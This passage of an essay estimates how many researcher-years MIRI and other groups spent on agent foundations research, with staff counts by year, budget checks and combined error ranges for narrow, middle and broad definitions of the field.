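Yudkowsky's half is again a guess. He finished a long novel that year, and MIRI published a book of his essays.

MIRI also had research associates, who worked at other institutions. They had mostly been unpaid, but after the 2015 summer fundraiser MIRI began to pay them to spend "significant amounts of time" on its projects. Seven people did this work in 2015, including Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Only some of them worked on the core problems, and the paid arrangement began late in the year, so half a researcher-year seems a fair estimate for the group. That brings the 2015 total to about four researcher-years.

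Announcements of new staff can mislead too. In MIRI's *final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015), Soares named Mihály Bárász as one of three new researchers, due to start that autumn. By December, Bárász had deferred to 2016, and in August 2016 MIRI still expected the start only "at a future date". A count based on the original announcement would by then have been too high by most of a researcher-year.

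In 2016 MIRI had a larger team but divided its research between two agendas. The second, announced in May and led by Taylor, was about how to align systems that resemble present-day machine learning. By August, Soares expected it to take about half of MIRI's research effort. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch would work on it, while Fallenstein, Garrabrant and several associates would continue with logical uncertainty, decision theory and related problems. Yudkowsky and Soares would divide their time between research and writing.

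Fallenstein and Garrabrant therefore count as two researcher-years for 2016. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch contribute five months each, or 1.25 years. Yudkowsky might add 0.25 and the associates one, for a total of 4.5. Ending Taylor's count in May probably leaves out some work, because Taylor also co-authored the logical induction paper that MIRI published later that year. On the other hand, the team spent large parts of the first half of the year writing up old results and coordinating with other researchers.

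An outside count from the time is higher because it includes everyone working on MIRI's technical research, whichever agenda they followed. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a February 2017 survey of budgets, puts MIRI at seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

### 2017 to 2024: four people in a larger organisation

The team changed again in 2017. Garrabrant stayed, and MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen among the year's new research staff. Garrabrant later said he had been practising working with the same three. These four seem to have been the core of the agent foundations team. If Garrabrant worked all of 2017 and the three newcomers each worked three quarters of it, they spent 3.25 researcher-years. Adding 0.25 for the previous team's remaining work gives 3.5 for the year.

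From 2017 to 2020, MIRI as a whole focused mainly on a new programme that relied heavily on engineering, and it published little about this work because it feared helping others to build dangerous AI. In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff also reported that they now expected human-level AI sooner than before. The programme's reliance on engineering makes "research staff" an unreliable category. For example, MIRI listed Jesse Liptrap among the research staff it hired in 2017, but its December newsletter (MIRI, 2017) introduced Liptrap as one of the first members of its engineering team.

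At the end of 2017 MIRI planned to hire about ten research staff over two years. By December 2019 it had added eight, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the team to 20. That implies about 11 research staff at the end of 2017 and 19 two years later. If the team grew steadily, it averaged 13 in 2018 and 17 in 2019. Assuming 20 for 2020 brings the three-year total to 50 researcher-years. If four people worked on agent foundations throughout, they account for 12 of those, which leaves 38 for other research.

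Some of the other research MIRI disclosed was clearly not agent foundations. Edward Kmett worked on programming languages that are both efficient and open to formal proof, and much of the programme used Haskell. Evan Hubinger's work is harder to classify. He studied how training might produce a system with goals of its own, a problem Garrabrant considered as important as those in *Embedded Agency*, but Hubinger's plans for MIRI concerned a particular method of training AI systems.

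The research that stayed private may have been closer to agent foundations than its tools suggest. Soares described its progress as gradually becoming less confused, as several seemingly different problems turned out to need the same mathematics, such as order theory. An outsider would struggle to distinguish that from foundational work on agency. But MIRI treated agent foundations as a separate programme with its own team, and it hired software engineers for the newer one. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the newer programme had largely failed.

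The central estimate leaves out all 38 of these researcher-years, and the high estimate includes 11 of them. Including them all would raise MIRI's central total from about 48 to 86, a larger change than any other single decision about its staff would make. Readers who want to know how much thought the core problems have received have little reason to include them, especially since other researchers can't build on results they have never seen.

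The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. The central estimate assumes it kept four full-time members until 2024. The low estimate assumes three, in case somebody left earlier or spent much of their time on other things. The estimates exclude Kosoy's research after 2016, because she ran a separate programme.

### How the programme ended

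MIRI (2024) announced in its June newsletter that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of that month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. As AI advanced, they increasingly doubted that this kind of work would yield significant results in time, and they turned to other priorities. By then, MIRI had made policy and public communication its main activities.

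MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own restricted funding while MIRI handled the administration, an arrangement MIRI already had with the forecasting project AI Impacts. They decided against both. The programme therefore ended because MIRI's leaders changed their minds about its prospects, not because its researchers had abandoned the subject.

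The decision reduced the team's research time even before anyone left. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski wrote that discussions about the team's future, followed by grant applications and job hunting, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. Four people working for those six months would make two researcher-years, but they probably managed closer to 1.5. By 8 August, Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and was returning to research, though he had not yet secured a grant.

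Some researchers may have stayed. In 2026 MIRI still listed Eisenstat and Fallenstein under "Research" on its team page, and in late 2025 it said that it continued to support a small amount of technical alignment research. If both worked full time on agent foundations from July 2024 to March 2026, they would add 3.5 researcher-years. We can't tell from the team page what they worked on or for how many hours, so the count ends in June 2024.

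### The count by year

The table collects these figures. The evidence for the years before 2013 isn't good enough to estimate each year separately, so the table gives totals for longer periods.

| Period | Low | Central | High | Who the central figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | 0 | 1 | 3 | A third of Yudkowsky's time |
| 2003–2005 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | Half of Yudkowsky's time |
| 2006–2012 | 1 | 3.5 | 7 | A quarter of Yudkowsky's time, summer collaborators, papers and a workshop |
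| 2013 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Yudkowsky, Altair and workshop visitors |
| 2014 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | Fallenstein and Soares from April, half of Yudkowsky's time |
| 2015 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 | Research fellows by months worked, plus associates |
| 2016 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 | As in 2015, without the machine learning agenda |
| 2017 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 | Garrabrant, with Demski, Eisenstat and Benson-Tilsen for part of the year |
| 2018 | 3 | 4 | 7 | The same four |
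| 2019 | 3 | 4 | 8 | The same four |
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 8 | The same four |
| 2021 | 3 | 4 | 5 | The same four |
| 2022 | 3 | 4 | 5 | The same four |
| 2023 | 3 | 4 | 5 | The same four |
| 2024 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | The same four until June, with time lost to the closure |
| Total | 31.5 | 47.5 | 79 | |

The central estimates are 8 researcher-years up to 2013, 10.5 from 2014 to 2016, and 29 from 2017 onward. More than half of MIRI's work on agent foundations therefore came after it had made something else its priority.

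The central figures are meant for the narrow count but are slightly too high for it, because MIRI's agent foundations agenda also covered corrigibility and the learning of human values, which belong in the middle count at most. In 2015 MIRI gave corrigibility a middling priority and value learning a low one, so including them probably adds a few researcher-years to the total. The high figures are closer to a middle count, because they include part of the machine learning agenda and other theoretical work.

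The low total is the sum of the low figures and the high total is the sum of the high ones, as in McAleese's 2022 estimate. This would make the range too wide if the errors were independent, but here many of them have the same cause. Someone who thinks Yudkowsky did little research in 2004 will probably think the same about 2008, and someone who counts the private research in 2018 will also count it in 2019. It is therefore reasonable to keep most of the range's width.

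### Garrabrant's average of four

Garrabrant recalls an average of about four public-facing researchers over the decade to 2021, which implies about 40 researcher-years. The table's central value for 2012 to 2021 is 32.5 researcher-years (an average of 3.25 researchers), with a range of 23 to 54. Garrabrant's figure is well inside that range but about a quarter above the central value.

Most of the gap disappears if Garrabrant was thinking of headcounts. MIRI had one researcher at the end of 2013, three at the end of 2014, six at the end of 2015 and, by the outside count, seven at the end of 2016. With one for 2012 and four for each year from 2017 to 2021, the ten headcounts add up to 38, an average of 3.8, which someone would remember as Garrabrant's "like 4". Headcounts give a higher total than the table because they count a full year for people who arrived in December and include Yudkowsky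 and the machine learning researchers in full.

The agreement is more convincing for 2013 to 2016 than for later years, because MIRI's annual reviews and announcements provide the names and most of the starting dates independently of Garrabrant's memory. From 2017, the evidence for a team of four comes partly from Garrabrant himself, so it does little to confirm his average. He also didn't join MIRI until December 2015, so he wasn't there for the earliest years he described.

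Garrabrant's recollection of 40 researcher-years covers only 2012 to 2021. The table has another 5.5 for the years before that and 9.5 for the years after, which would bring the total to 55, so his recollection and the staff records together suggest a total of about 50.

### Why ten staff since 2000 gives 240

Someone who knew only MIRI's age and rough size might estimate its effort in a single line. Suppose it had ten staff from 2000 to 2024. Or suppose the staff grew in a straight line from zero in 2000 to 15 in 2022. The results, next to Garrabrant's, are

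constant staff: 10 × 24 = 240,

straight-line growth: ½ × 15 × 22 = 165,

Garrabrant's average: 4 × 10 = 40.

The first estimate is six times Garrabrant's, because it has 2.5 times as many people over a period 2.4 times as long. The second has an average of 7.5 people, nearly twice as many as his, for 22 years instead of ten. So part of the difference comes from the dates. Over his ten years, 2012 to 2021, the first estimate's constant staff would give 100 researcher-years, and the second's straight-line growth would give 116.

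The remaining disagreement is about who counts as an agent foundations researcher. Both estimates count everyone at MIRI, though far from everyone there was one in its early and late years. The estimate that assumes straight-line growth implies between nine and ten researchers at the end of 2013, when MIRI had one researcher and four other staff. It gives a total of 58 researcher-years up to the end of 2012, compared with six in the central column of the table. Assuming a constant staff of ten gives 130 over the same period.

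For later years the straight line fits MIRI's size better but still overestimates the number of people working on agent foundations. It reaches 14 people by the end of 2019, when MIRI had 19 research staff, only about four of whom worked on agent foundations. A more accurate staff count would have made the estimate worse by adding more people who worked on something else.

The agent foundations team reached its full size of four by about 2016 and stayed that size until it closed. Assuming straight-line growth would also wrongly imply that most of the effort is recent and still increasing.

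### A budget check

MIRI's spending offers a separate test of the staff numbers. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year, which would have allowed it to hire four to six more full-time researchers. That works out at $250,000 to $375,000 per researcher, including support. (Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about the research and gave $500,000 instead.)

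MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, which would have paid for 4.4 to 6.6 people at the same cost per researcher. The table lists four people for that year, and MIRI had six research fellows at the end of the year. For 2016, the outside survey gives a budget of $1.75 million, which would have paid for 4.7 to 7 people, and a count of seven fellows.

The match is good, though the method should give slightly too many researchers. The $1.5 million was for additional staff at an organisation that already had an office and an executive director, while the cost of the first few researchers includes those too. Soares's plans for a larger MIRI imply a similar cost per researcher. He told Open Philanthropy that $3 million to $4 million a year would pay for nine core researchers, four to eight supporting ones, and the other staff needed. If the smaller budget goes with the smaller team, each researcher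 costs about $230,000.

The check also works for MIRI's research staff in later years. MIRI spent around $6 million in 2019, enough for 16 to 24 researchers, and its team averaged about 17. But we can't tell from a budget what those researchers worked on. From 2019 to 2024 MIRI spent at least $5.4 million a year, more than $32 million in total. Even at $375,000 per researcher-year, that would have paid for 86 researcher-years, while the table lists 21.5 for agent foundations. The rest went to the engineering programme and, later, to policy and communication.

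General grants to MIRI also need to be scaled down to agent foundations' share of its research staff. In late 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million to spend over three years, enough for 10 to 15 researcher-years. About a quarter of MIRI's research staff worked on agent foundations in those years, so that share of the grant would have paid for about three researcher-years. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded MIRI $250,000 over three years specifically for the agent foundations agenda, enough for one researcher-year at most.

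## How many researcher-years were spent outside MIRI?

Outside MIRI, individuals and very small groups have done most of the work on agent foundations. The longest-running group, Vanessa Kosoy's, has had two or three researchers at a time and accounts for about 20 researcher-years. Several others account for roughly ten each, and amateurs on web forums may have contributed nearly as much as Kosoy's group. Start dates and working hours are mostly unknown, so many of the figures below rest on assumptions, which readers can change. All the figures count time through the end of 2026.

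### Unpaid work since 2009

Much of the early work on alignment-oriented decision theory took place on LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, and on the mailing list that followed MIRI's 2010 workshop. Updateless decision theory first appeared on the forum. In 2010 Vladimir Slepnev showed how two programs that can read each other's source code could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each program looks for a proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. By Löb's theorem, both programs find a proof, so both cooperate. This work was research, though nobody was paid for it.

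Suppose ten regular contributors each spent five hours a week on the subject from 2009 to 2013. With a 35-hour week as full time, that makes

10 × 5/35 × 5 ≈ 7 researcher-years.

Five people at three hours a week would make 2 researcher-years, and fifteen people at ten hours would make 21. The number of regulars is the safer guess, because their names are still on the posts. The hours also depend on what counts as research. Learning decision theory in the comments wasn't research, but the regulars developed many of their ideas by arguing there.

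Some of the most active amateurs later found paid work on the subject. Benya Fallenstein and Patrick LaVictoire, for example, joined MIRI, so their later years are already in MIRI's total. If six others continued at five hours a week from 2014 to 2026, they add another 11 researcher-years, with a range of 3 to 30. The early discussions belong in the narrow count, but the later ones go in the middle count because they were about agency more broadly.

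### Vanessa Kosoy and CORAL

The Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) works on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism. McAleese's 2025 list has CORAL as founded in 2017, with two FTEs. The central estimate here is 20 researcher-years, or two people for ten years.

The team is Kosoy and Alex Appel, who writes as "Diffractor". If Appel joined only in 2020, when the two began publishing on infra-Bayesianism, and then worked half time, the total drops to 13.5 researcher-years. Arb Research estimated that the agenda had three FTEs in 2025, and also listed Gergely Szücs. If the team has had three people since 2020, the total rises to 27.

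CORAL's spending fits a team of two or three. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reported spending about $400,000 in the previous year and asked for money to hire a third researcher, but raised none. The spending comes to $200,000 each for two people or $133,000 for three, somewhat less than an extra researcher would have cost MIRI in 2016.

The same document shows how counting researchers from grants can give the wrong total. Some of the $400,000 came from MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that makes small grants for work on AI risk, and both paid Kosoy directly. Adding up grants to CORAL would miss this money, and dividing MIRI's budget by the cost of a researcher might credit MIRI with part of Kosoy's year. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) supports the agenda through two grants. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists one to Kosoy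 at CORAL, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the other under a different host organisation, so counting one researcher per grant would count Kosoy twice.

All 20 researcher-years go in the middle count, for the reasons given earlier. One of CORAL's three current focus areas is a theory of "metacognitive agents", which Kosoy expects to explain logical uncertainty, among other things. Sorting the work by project would therefore move up to a third of the recent years into the narrow count.

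### John Wentworth and David Lorell

Wentworth and Lorell work together on natural abstractions. In 2025 they published on "natural latents", which are hidden variables that agents with different concepts should still be able to translate into each other's terms. They also proposed a solution to the shutdown problem, which is how to build an agent that doesn't resist being switched off.

Wentworth and Lorell have no staff page with dates. Wentworth was clearly not new to the subject when he set out *The Plan* in 2021. If he has worked on it full time since 2020 and Lorell since 2023, they have spent 7 + 4 = 11 researcher-years. If each started a year earlier, the total is 13. If each started a year later and spent a quarter of that time on teaching and other projects, the total is about 7.

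### Dovetail: five people or two FTEs?

Dovetail is a research group that Alex Altair leads with Alfred Harwood. McAleese lists it with five FTEs since 2022, while another published estimate is two. The estimates may differ because only one counts students. Dovetail's *Contributors* page names five people, three of whom were students, including two undergraduates. Harwood became interested in the subject only in January 2024.

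Altair also published a record of hours, which is rare in this field. *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (Altair, 2025) describes how he hired four fellows in late 2024 with a $60,000 grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. By mid-February they had earned about $24,000 at $25 an hour, which is 960 hours of work. A full-time year of 46 weeks at 35 hours is 1,610 hours, so the four fellows together had worked 0.6 researcher-years. The fellowship had effectively lasted three months, in which four full-time people would have worked one researcher-year.

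While the fellowship ran, the fellows were about 2.4 FTEs, and the whole group was 3.4 if Altair worked full time. The average over a year is lower. Altair expected to spend the rest of the grant on a few more months, and after his other expenses it would pay for about 0.8 researcher-years. That would bring the year's total to 1.4 researcher-years for the fellows and 2.4 for the group, close to the lower published estimate. McAleese's figure of five is accurate as a headcount.

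Altair said in the same report that he had been doing research for three years, which makes about five by the end of 2026. The group has grown since. When Dovetail (2025) advertised its next fellowship, it had a grant from ARIA and planned for Altair and Harwood to lead four to six others, working between half and full time. Fellows would join for ten weeks, and some would stay for a year. At least six people joined the round that began that November, and the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised another in April 2026.

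If five fellows at three-quarters time had stayed from November 2025 to the end of 2026, they would have spent 4.4 researcher-years. Two separate groups of five that each left after ten weeks would have spent only 1.6. Taking 3 as a compromise, and adding a year and a half for Harwood since the first fellowship, Dovetail's total is

5 + 1.4 + 1.5 + 3 ≈ 11 researcher-years.

A constant staff of five since 2022 would give 25.

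### Other independent researchers and trainees

McAleese lists one more active group under agent foundations, Orthogonal, with one FTE since 2023. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, wanted to define a goal mathematically that would be safe to give to an AI of any power. We count three researcher-years, for 2023 to 2025, with a range of 1 to 6 because the work may have stopped early or a second person may have contributed.

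A larger, less clearly defined group works on corrigibility and on other theories of agency. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, also works on the shutdown problem. Max Harms has proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Sahil K and several colleagues work on what they call high-actuation spaces, looking for a way to describe an AI's goals that would still apply if future systems ran on something quite unlike today's neural networks. Many of these people have other projects too. For example, Chris Pang, one of Sahil K's colleagues, leads a separate ARIA project on human learning. If the group's work amounted to four FTEs from 2023 to 2026, that would make 16 researcher-years, but the true number could be anywhere from 6 to 40.

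Staff lists also tend to miss trainees. Programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp match newcomers with a mentor for a few months, and a few of the mentors work on agent foundations. If ten trainees a year spent three months each on the subject from 2021 to 2026, their time would total 15 researcher-years. But they would spend most of that time learning. Altair ran an AI Safety Camp project before his fellowship, and in both he found that people needed about three months to get up to speed. Dovetail's later advertisement gives a figure of six weeks out of ten.

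Counting only the four weeks in ten left for research leaves 6 of the 15 researcher-years. In their first three months, Altair's fellows produced four explanations of existing ideas, two posts with small original results and two opinion pieces. That is useful training, but most of it isn't new knowledge by research statisticians' standards. Someone who counts only original results might put the total for all the trainees at 2 researcher-years.

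### Where MIRI's researchers went

When MIRI closed its agent foundations programme in June 2024, its researchers had no new employer. Demski asked readers for monthly pledges on Patreon, and a commenter calculated that he would need hundreds of people pledging at the highest tier to make up a salary. Demski still planned to continue working on tiling agents.

The work continued in 2025, when Demski published on trust between agents, Sam Eisenstat on condensation (a new theory of concepts), and Scott Garrabrant and co-authors on factored space models (a way to infer what causes what). Eisenstat stayed on MIRI's team page, but the count for MIRI ends in June 2024, so his later time belongs here. Three people working full time from July 2024 to August 2026 would make 6.5 researcher-years. Subtracting a third for grant applications, odd jobs and other research leaves 4.3.

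By early September 2026 all three worked for the same employer again. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a group consisting of himself, Demski, Eisenstat, Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. The group plans to continue "in the spirit of" MIRI's team, and its first projects are about concepts, trust and the foundations of game theory. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the fourth member of MIRI's last team, is not in the group. Five people working for the last four months of 2026 add 1.7 researcher-years, for a total of 6 researcher-years on this line of work since it left MIRI.

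Researchers from the British government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus launched the non-profit Resolution, initially called Sequent, in June 2026. It is much better funded than any earlier work on agent foundations. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has committed $108 million, with another $52 million if hiring goes well and Resolution needs the computing power. MIRI spent about $32 million from 2019 through 2024.

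Most of this money will pay for other work, however. Resolution wants 40 to 80 FTEs within two years, and agent foundations is one of many topics, alongside learning theory, methods for supervising AI systems and automating research. But Gillen's team of five does plan to grow, hiring experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

### Work at the edge of the field

Most of the remaining groups work on more than agent foundations, so we have to guess what share of each group's work was about agency.

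The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at the University of Oxford, founded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. McAleese gives it ten technical FTEs from 2005 to 2024, or 190 researcher-years if staffing was constant. Only a small part of that was theory of agency. Stuart Armstrong worked there for about a decade on corrigibility and on how an agent should choose when it may have copies, and others occasionally wrote on related questions. If one in ten of the technical staff worked on theory of agency, the total is 19 researcher-years, with a range of 10 to 38. About half of this work was done for the sake of alignment and belongs in the middle count.

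The Causal Incentives Working Group studies causal models of agents. Arb Research lists it among the safety teams at Google DeepMind, where its best-known members, Tom Everitt and Jonathan Richens, work, but other members have been at universities. The group's size is unclear. Three FTEs from 2019 through 2026 would make 24 researcher-years, one would make 8 and five would make 40. The middle count includes all of the group's work.

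Universal AI has a longer history. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, and several of his doctoral students, such as Shane Legg, Jan Leike and Everitt, wrote their theses on it or on closely related questions. If Hutter has spent half his time on the theory since then, six doctoral students spent three and a half years each, and postdocs and collaborators added ten, the total is

13.5 + 21 + 10 ≈ 45 researcher-years.

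The total outside MIRI could be as low as 25 researcher-years or as high as 80. This is nearly as much as MIRI's whole programme, but little of it dealt with the core problems. Recent work by Cole Wyeth and Hutter on embedded versions of AIXI does address them, and together with a few earlier papers it might add three researcher-years to the narrow count.

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how to avoid futures with a great deal of suffering, including ones in which powerful AI systems come into conflict. McAleese lists it with five FTEs and a founding date of 2013, which makes 35 researcher-years to the end of 2026 if staff numbers grew in a straight line. If two fifths of that went into decision theory and the theory of bargaining, 14 researcher-years are relevant, with a range of 7 to 28. McAleese also lists eight FTEs since 2022, or 40 researcher-years, for the Foundations of Cooperative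 AI Lab, Vincent Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon University. Perhaps half of those were spent on how agents should reason about each other, and the rest on topics such as voting rules. We put half of each group's relevant work in the narrow count, because it is decision theory with AI in mind, and the other half in the broad count.

### The count by group

The table collects these estimates. It also has a column for current FTEs.

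| Group or activity | Researcher-years to the end of 2026 (range) | FTEs in late 2026 | Smallest count that includes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid decision theory, 2009–2013 | 7 (2–21) | – | Narrow |
| Unpaid work, 2014–2026 | 11 (3–30) | 1 | Middle |
| CORAL | 20 (14–27) | 3 | Middle |
| Wentworth and Lorell | 11 (7–13) | 2 | Middle |
| Dovetail | 11 (7–16) | 5 | Middle |
| Orthogonal | 3 (1–6) | – | Middle |
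| Corrigibility and high-actuation spaces | 16 (6–40) | 4 | Middle |
| Trainees outside Dovetail | 6 (2–15) | 1 | Middle |
| Former MIRI researchers and Resolution's team | 6 (3–8) | 5 | Narrow |
| Causal models of agents | 24 (8–40) | 3 | Middle |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 19 (10–38) | – | Half middle, half broad |
| Universal AI | 45 (25–80) | 3 | Broad, with 3 researcher-years in the narrow count |
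| Center on Long-Term Risk | 14 (7–28) | 2 | Half narrow, half broad |
| Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab | 20 (10–40) | 4 | Half narrow, half broad |

The figures for CORAL and Dovetail are the most reliable, because they start from named people and some financial records. The figures for amateurs, corrigibility and causal models are the least reliable, and in each case the high figure is at least five times the low one. Several people appear in more than one row, but for different years. For example, Everitt moved from universal AI to causal models, and Caspar Oesterheld moved from the Center on Long-Term Risk to Conitzer's lab.

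### How many people work on agent foundations now?

The last column of the table adds up to 9 FTEs in the narrow count, 28 in the middle count and 33 in the broad count. The only published estimates to compare these with are Arb Research's for 2025, which cover separate research agendas.

| Entry in the 2025 review | Estimated FTEs | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
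| Tiling agents | 1–10 | 1 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 5 |
| High-actuation spaces | 1–10 | 8 |
| Corrigibility: behavior alignment theory | 1–10 | 6 |
| Corrigibility: other | 1–10 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | No figure | 8 |
| Sum | 8–53 | 32 |

The sum of names is too high because four people appear twice. Demski and Eisenstat are each listed under agent foundations and one other entry, and Wentworth and Lorell are both listed under natural abstractions and behavior alignment theory. Counting each person once gives 28 people.

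The repeated names distort the sum of FTEs less. The agent foundations entry has no FTE figure, so the sum can count Demski and Eisenstat only once each. It could count Wentworth and Lorell twice, which would make it too high by at most two FTEs. Adding an estimate for all eight people under agent foundations would count Demski and Eisenstat again, but adding none leaves out Altair, Harwood and their three students, who appear nowhere else in these entries.

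The upper end of 53 is hard to believe. The six entries with figures name 22 different people, so even if all of them worked full time, there would have to be 31 more whom the compilers didn't name. The lower end is more plausible, though it includes only one FTE for natural abstractions, and Wentworth and Lorell alone might account for more than that. Using the geometric mean of each wide range (the square root of 1 × 10, or about 3.2) gives a total of 19. The table of groups has about 12 for the same lines of work, on the assumption that many of the people named have other commitments. A fair range for the middle count in late 2026, including the causal and decision theory groups, is 15 to 45 FTEs.

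Google DeepMind is the hardest employer to count. In June 2026, two AI safety researchers posted *PSA*, a short, rough list of everyone they knew to be working directly on the alignment of superintelligent AI. It included "agent foundations work" at Google DeepMind, without names or numbers. Commenters thought the list too narrow, and one estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, but that dispute was about research on current AI systems. Everitt, Richens and Hutter work at Google DeepMind, so the entry may well refer to people already in the table, and we add no researcher-years for it.

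New grants may also have created jobs that no list shows yet. In the first round of its Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose 60 projects from more than 800 applications, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. Arb Research lists UK AISI among the funders of Kosoy's agenda, but most of the 60 projects are probably about other things. If three of the projects each paid for one person to work on agency for a year, the middle count would rise by three researcher-years. A second round would add more, but a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. ARIA's grants in this area are worth up to £500,000 each. At the £36,000 a year that Dovetail offers its fellows, the largest grant would pay one salary for almost 14 years, which is more research time than Dovetail has accumulated since it began.

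## What total do these counts give, and how wide is the range?

The narrow count gives about 80 researcher-years, the middle count about 190 and the broad count about 380. The first two totals could be wrong by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and the third by a factor of up to two. The definition of the field affects the total more than any mistake about who worked where.

### The formula

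For group *g* in year *t*, let *h*(*g*, *t*) be the number of researchers and *s*(*g*, *t*) the average share of a full-time year that they spent on agent foundations. The total is

N = Σ_g Σₜ *h*(*g*, *t*) × *s*(*g*, *t*).

This is the earlier sum over individuals, with the individuals grouped. In 2016, for example, MIRI had seven research fellows, and half of the team stayed on agent foundations, according to a newsletter that the Future of Life Institute republished. That gives 7 × ½ = 3.5 researcher-years. The table for MIRI has 4.5 because it also includes research associates and the months before the team split.

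We have to multiply each year's headcount by the share of researchers working on agent foundations that year. Suppose a group has four researchers in its first year, all working on agent foundations, and 20 in its second, a fifth of whom work on it. The group has spent 4 + 4 = 8 researcher-years on agent foundations. Multiplying the average headcount (12) by the average share (60%) and by two years gives 14.4, which is 80% too high. MIRI changed in much the same way between 2016 and 2020, so multiplying its typical headcount by its typical share will overestimate its effort.

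MIRI's 2018 and 2020 reviews also list work by its research associates Stuart Armstrong and Vanessa Kosoy, but we count Armstrong's time in those years under the Future of Humanity Institute and Kosoy's under her own programme.

### The three totals

The broad count still lacks the philosophers who work on Newcomb's problem and similar puzzles without AI in mind. We have no staff list for them, so this figure is a guess. If ten philosophers at a time have each spent a fifth of the year on these puzzles since Nozick's 1969 paper, they have spent

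10 × 0.2 × 58 = 116 researcher-years.

A fifth of the year is a lot for someone who also teaches. Five philosophers each spending a tenth of the year on this work would give a total of 29 researcher-years, and 20 each spending three tenths would give 348.

The table adds this to the figures for MIRI and the other groups. When a group's work falls into two counts, its low and high figures are split the same way as its central figure. The estimate of three researcher-years on embedded versions of AIXI has a range of 2 to 5.

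| Count | Sum of low figures | Sum of central figures | Sum of high figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 47 | 81 | 147 |
| Middle | 100 | 192 | 353 |
| Broad | 166 | 377 | 829 |

MIRI makes up 59% of the narrow count, 25% of the middle one and 13% of the broad one.

### Combining the ranges

As in McAleese's 2022 survey, adding up all the low figures and all the high ones overstates the spread if the errors are independent. Taking the square root of the sum of squared margins gives a narrower range. In the narrow count, the high figures exceed the central ones by 31.5 researcher-years for MIRI, 14 for the early amateurs, 10 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, 7 for the Center on Long-Term Risk, and 2 each for MIRI's former researchers and embedded AIXI. The plain sum of these margins is 66.5, but

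√(31.5² + 14² + 10² + 7² + 2² + 2²) ≈ 37.

The upper end is then 81 + 37, or about 117 using the unrounded figures, instead of 147. The same calculation for the downward margins raises the lower end from 47 to 62.

This method is crude when the ranges are lopsided, as most of these are. A better one treats each input as a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, and assumes a 90% chance that the true value lies between the low and high figures. Adding the distributions' means and variances and fitting another lognormal to the result gives 62 to 118 for the narrow count and 158 to 245 for the middle one, almost the same ranges as the cruder method. The mean of the narrow count rises from 81 to 87, because the true values of a few inputs could be far above their estimates but none can be below zero.

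Errors offset each other less in the broad count, because the guess about philosophers accounts for 92% of the sum of squared upward margins and no other error is large enough to offset it. Counting the staff of CORAL or Dovetail more carefully would barely narrow that range.

### Errors that all the groups share

Some errors are independent. For example, knowing whether Dovetail had five FTEs in 2024 or an average of two, as Altair wrote in a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, would not help us estimate how many people worked with Kosoy.

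A mistake about what counts as research time would affect the count for every group. We mostly counted a year of full-time work as a full researcher-year. If a quarter of that time goes into grant applications, administration and other subjects, every figure should be a quarter lower. The middle count would then drop from 192 to 144, which is below the range of 163 to 245 that we get if the errors are independent.

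The same is true of people nobody has found. A commenter suspected an undercount of 50% to 100% in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. If that also applied to all the groups outside MIRI, the middle count would be between 264 and 337. The true undercount is probably smaller, because agent foundations is a small field where people tend to know each other.

A much larger estimate, of the researcher-years spent in the whole history of AI, has the same problem. niplav (2025), a forum user, added up a probability distribution for each year and got 150,000 to 5.4 million, a 36-fold range. The model calculates each year's researchers from a few growth rates, so an error in one rate carries over into every later year. Independent errors in the roughly 70 yearly figures would largely have cancelled.

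We can allow for shared errors with a correlation ρ between the groups. If *m*ᵢ is the margin for group *i*, the margin for the total is

√[(1 − ρ) × Σ*m*ᵢ² + ρ × (Σ*m*ᵢ)²].

This is the square-root rule when ρ = 0 and the plain sum of the margins when ρ = 1. We use ρ = 0.5 because the staffing errors are mostly independent and the definition errors are mostly shared. That value is a judgement, and nobody has the data to measure it.

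| Count | Central | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = ½) | Fully shared errors (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 81 | 62–117 | 54–134 | 47–147 |
| Middle | 192 | 163–245 | 124–312 | 100–353 |
| Broad | 377 | 282–619 | 213–739 | 166–829 |

The ranges in the fourth column are the ones we would use. Even they assume that the reader accepts the boundaries of each count.

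### Which input matters most?

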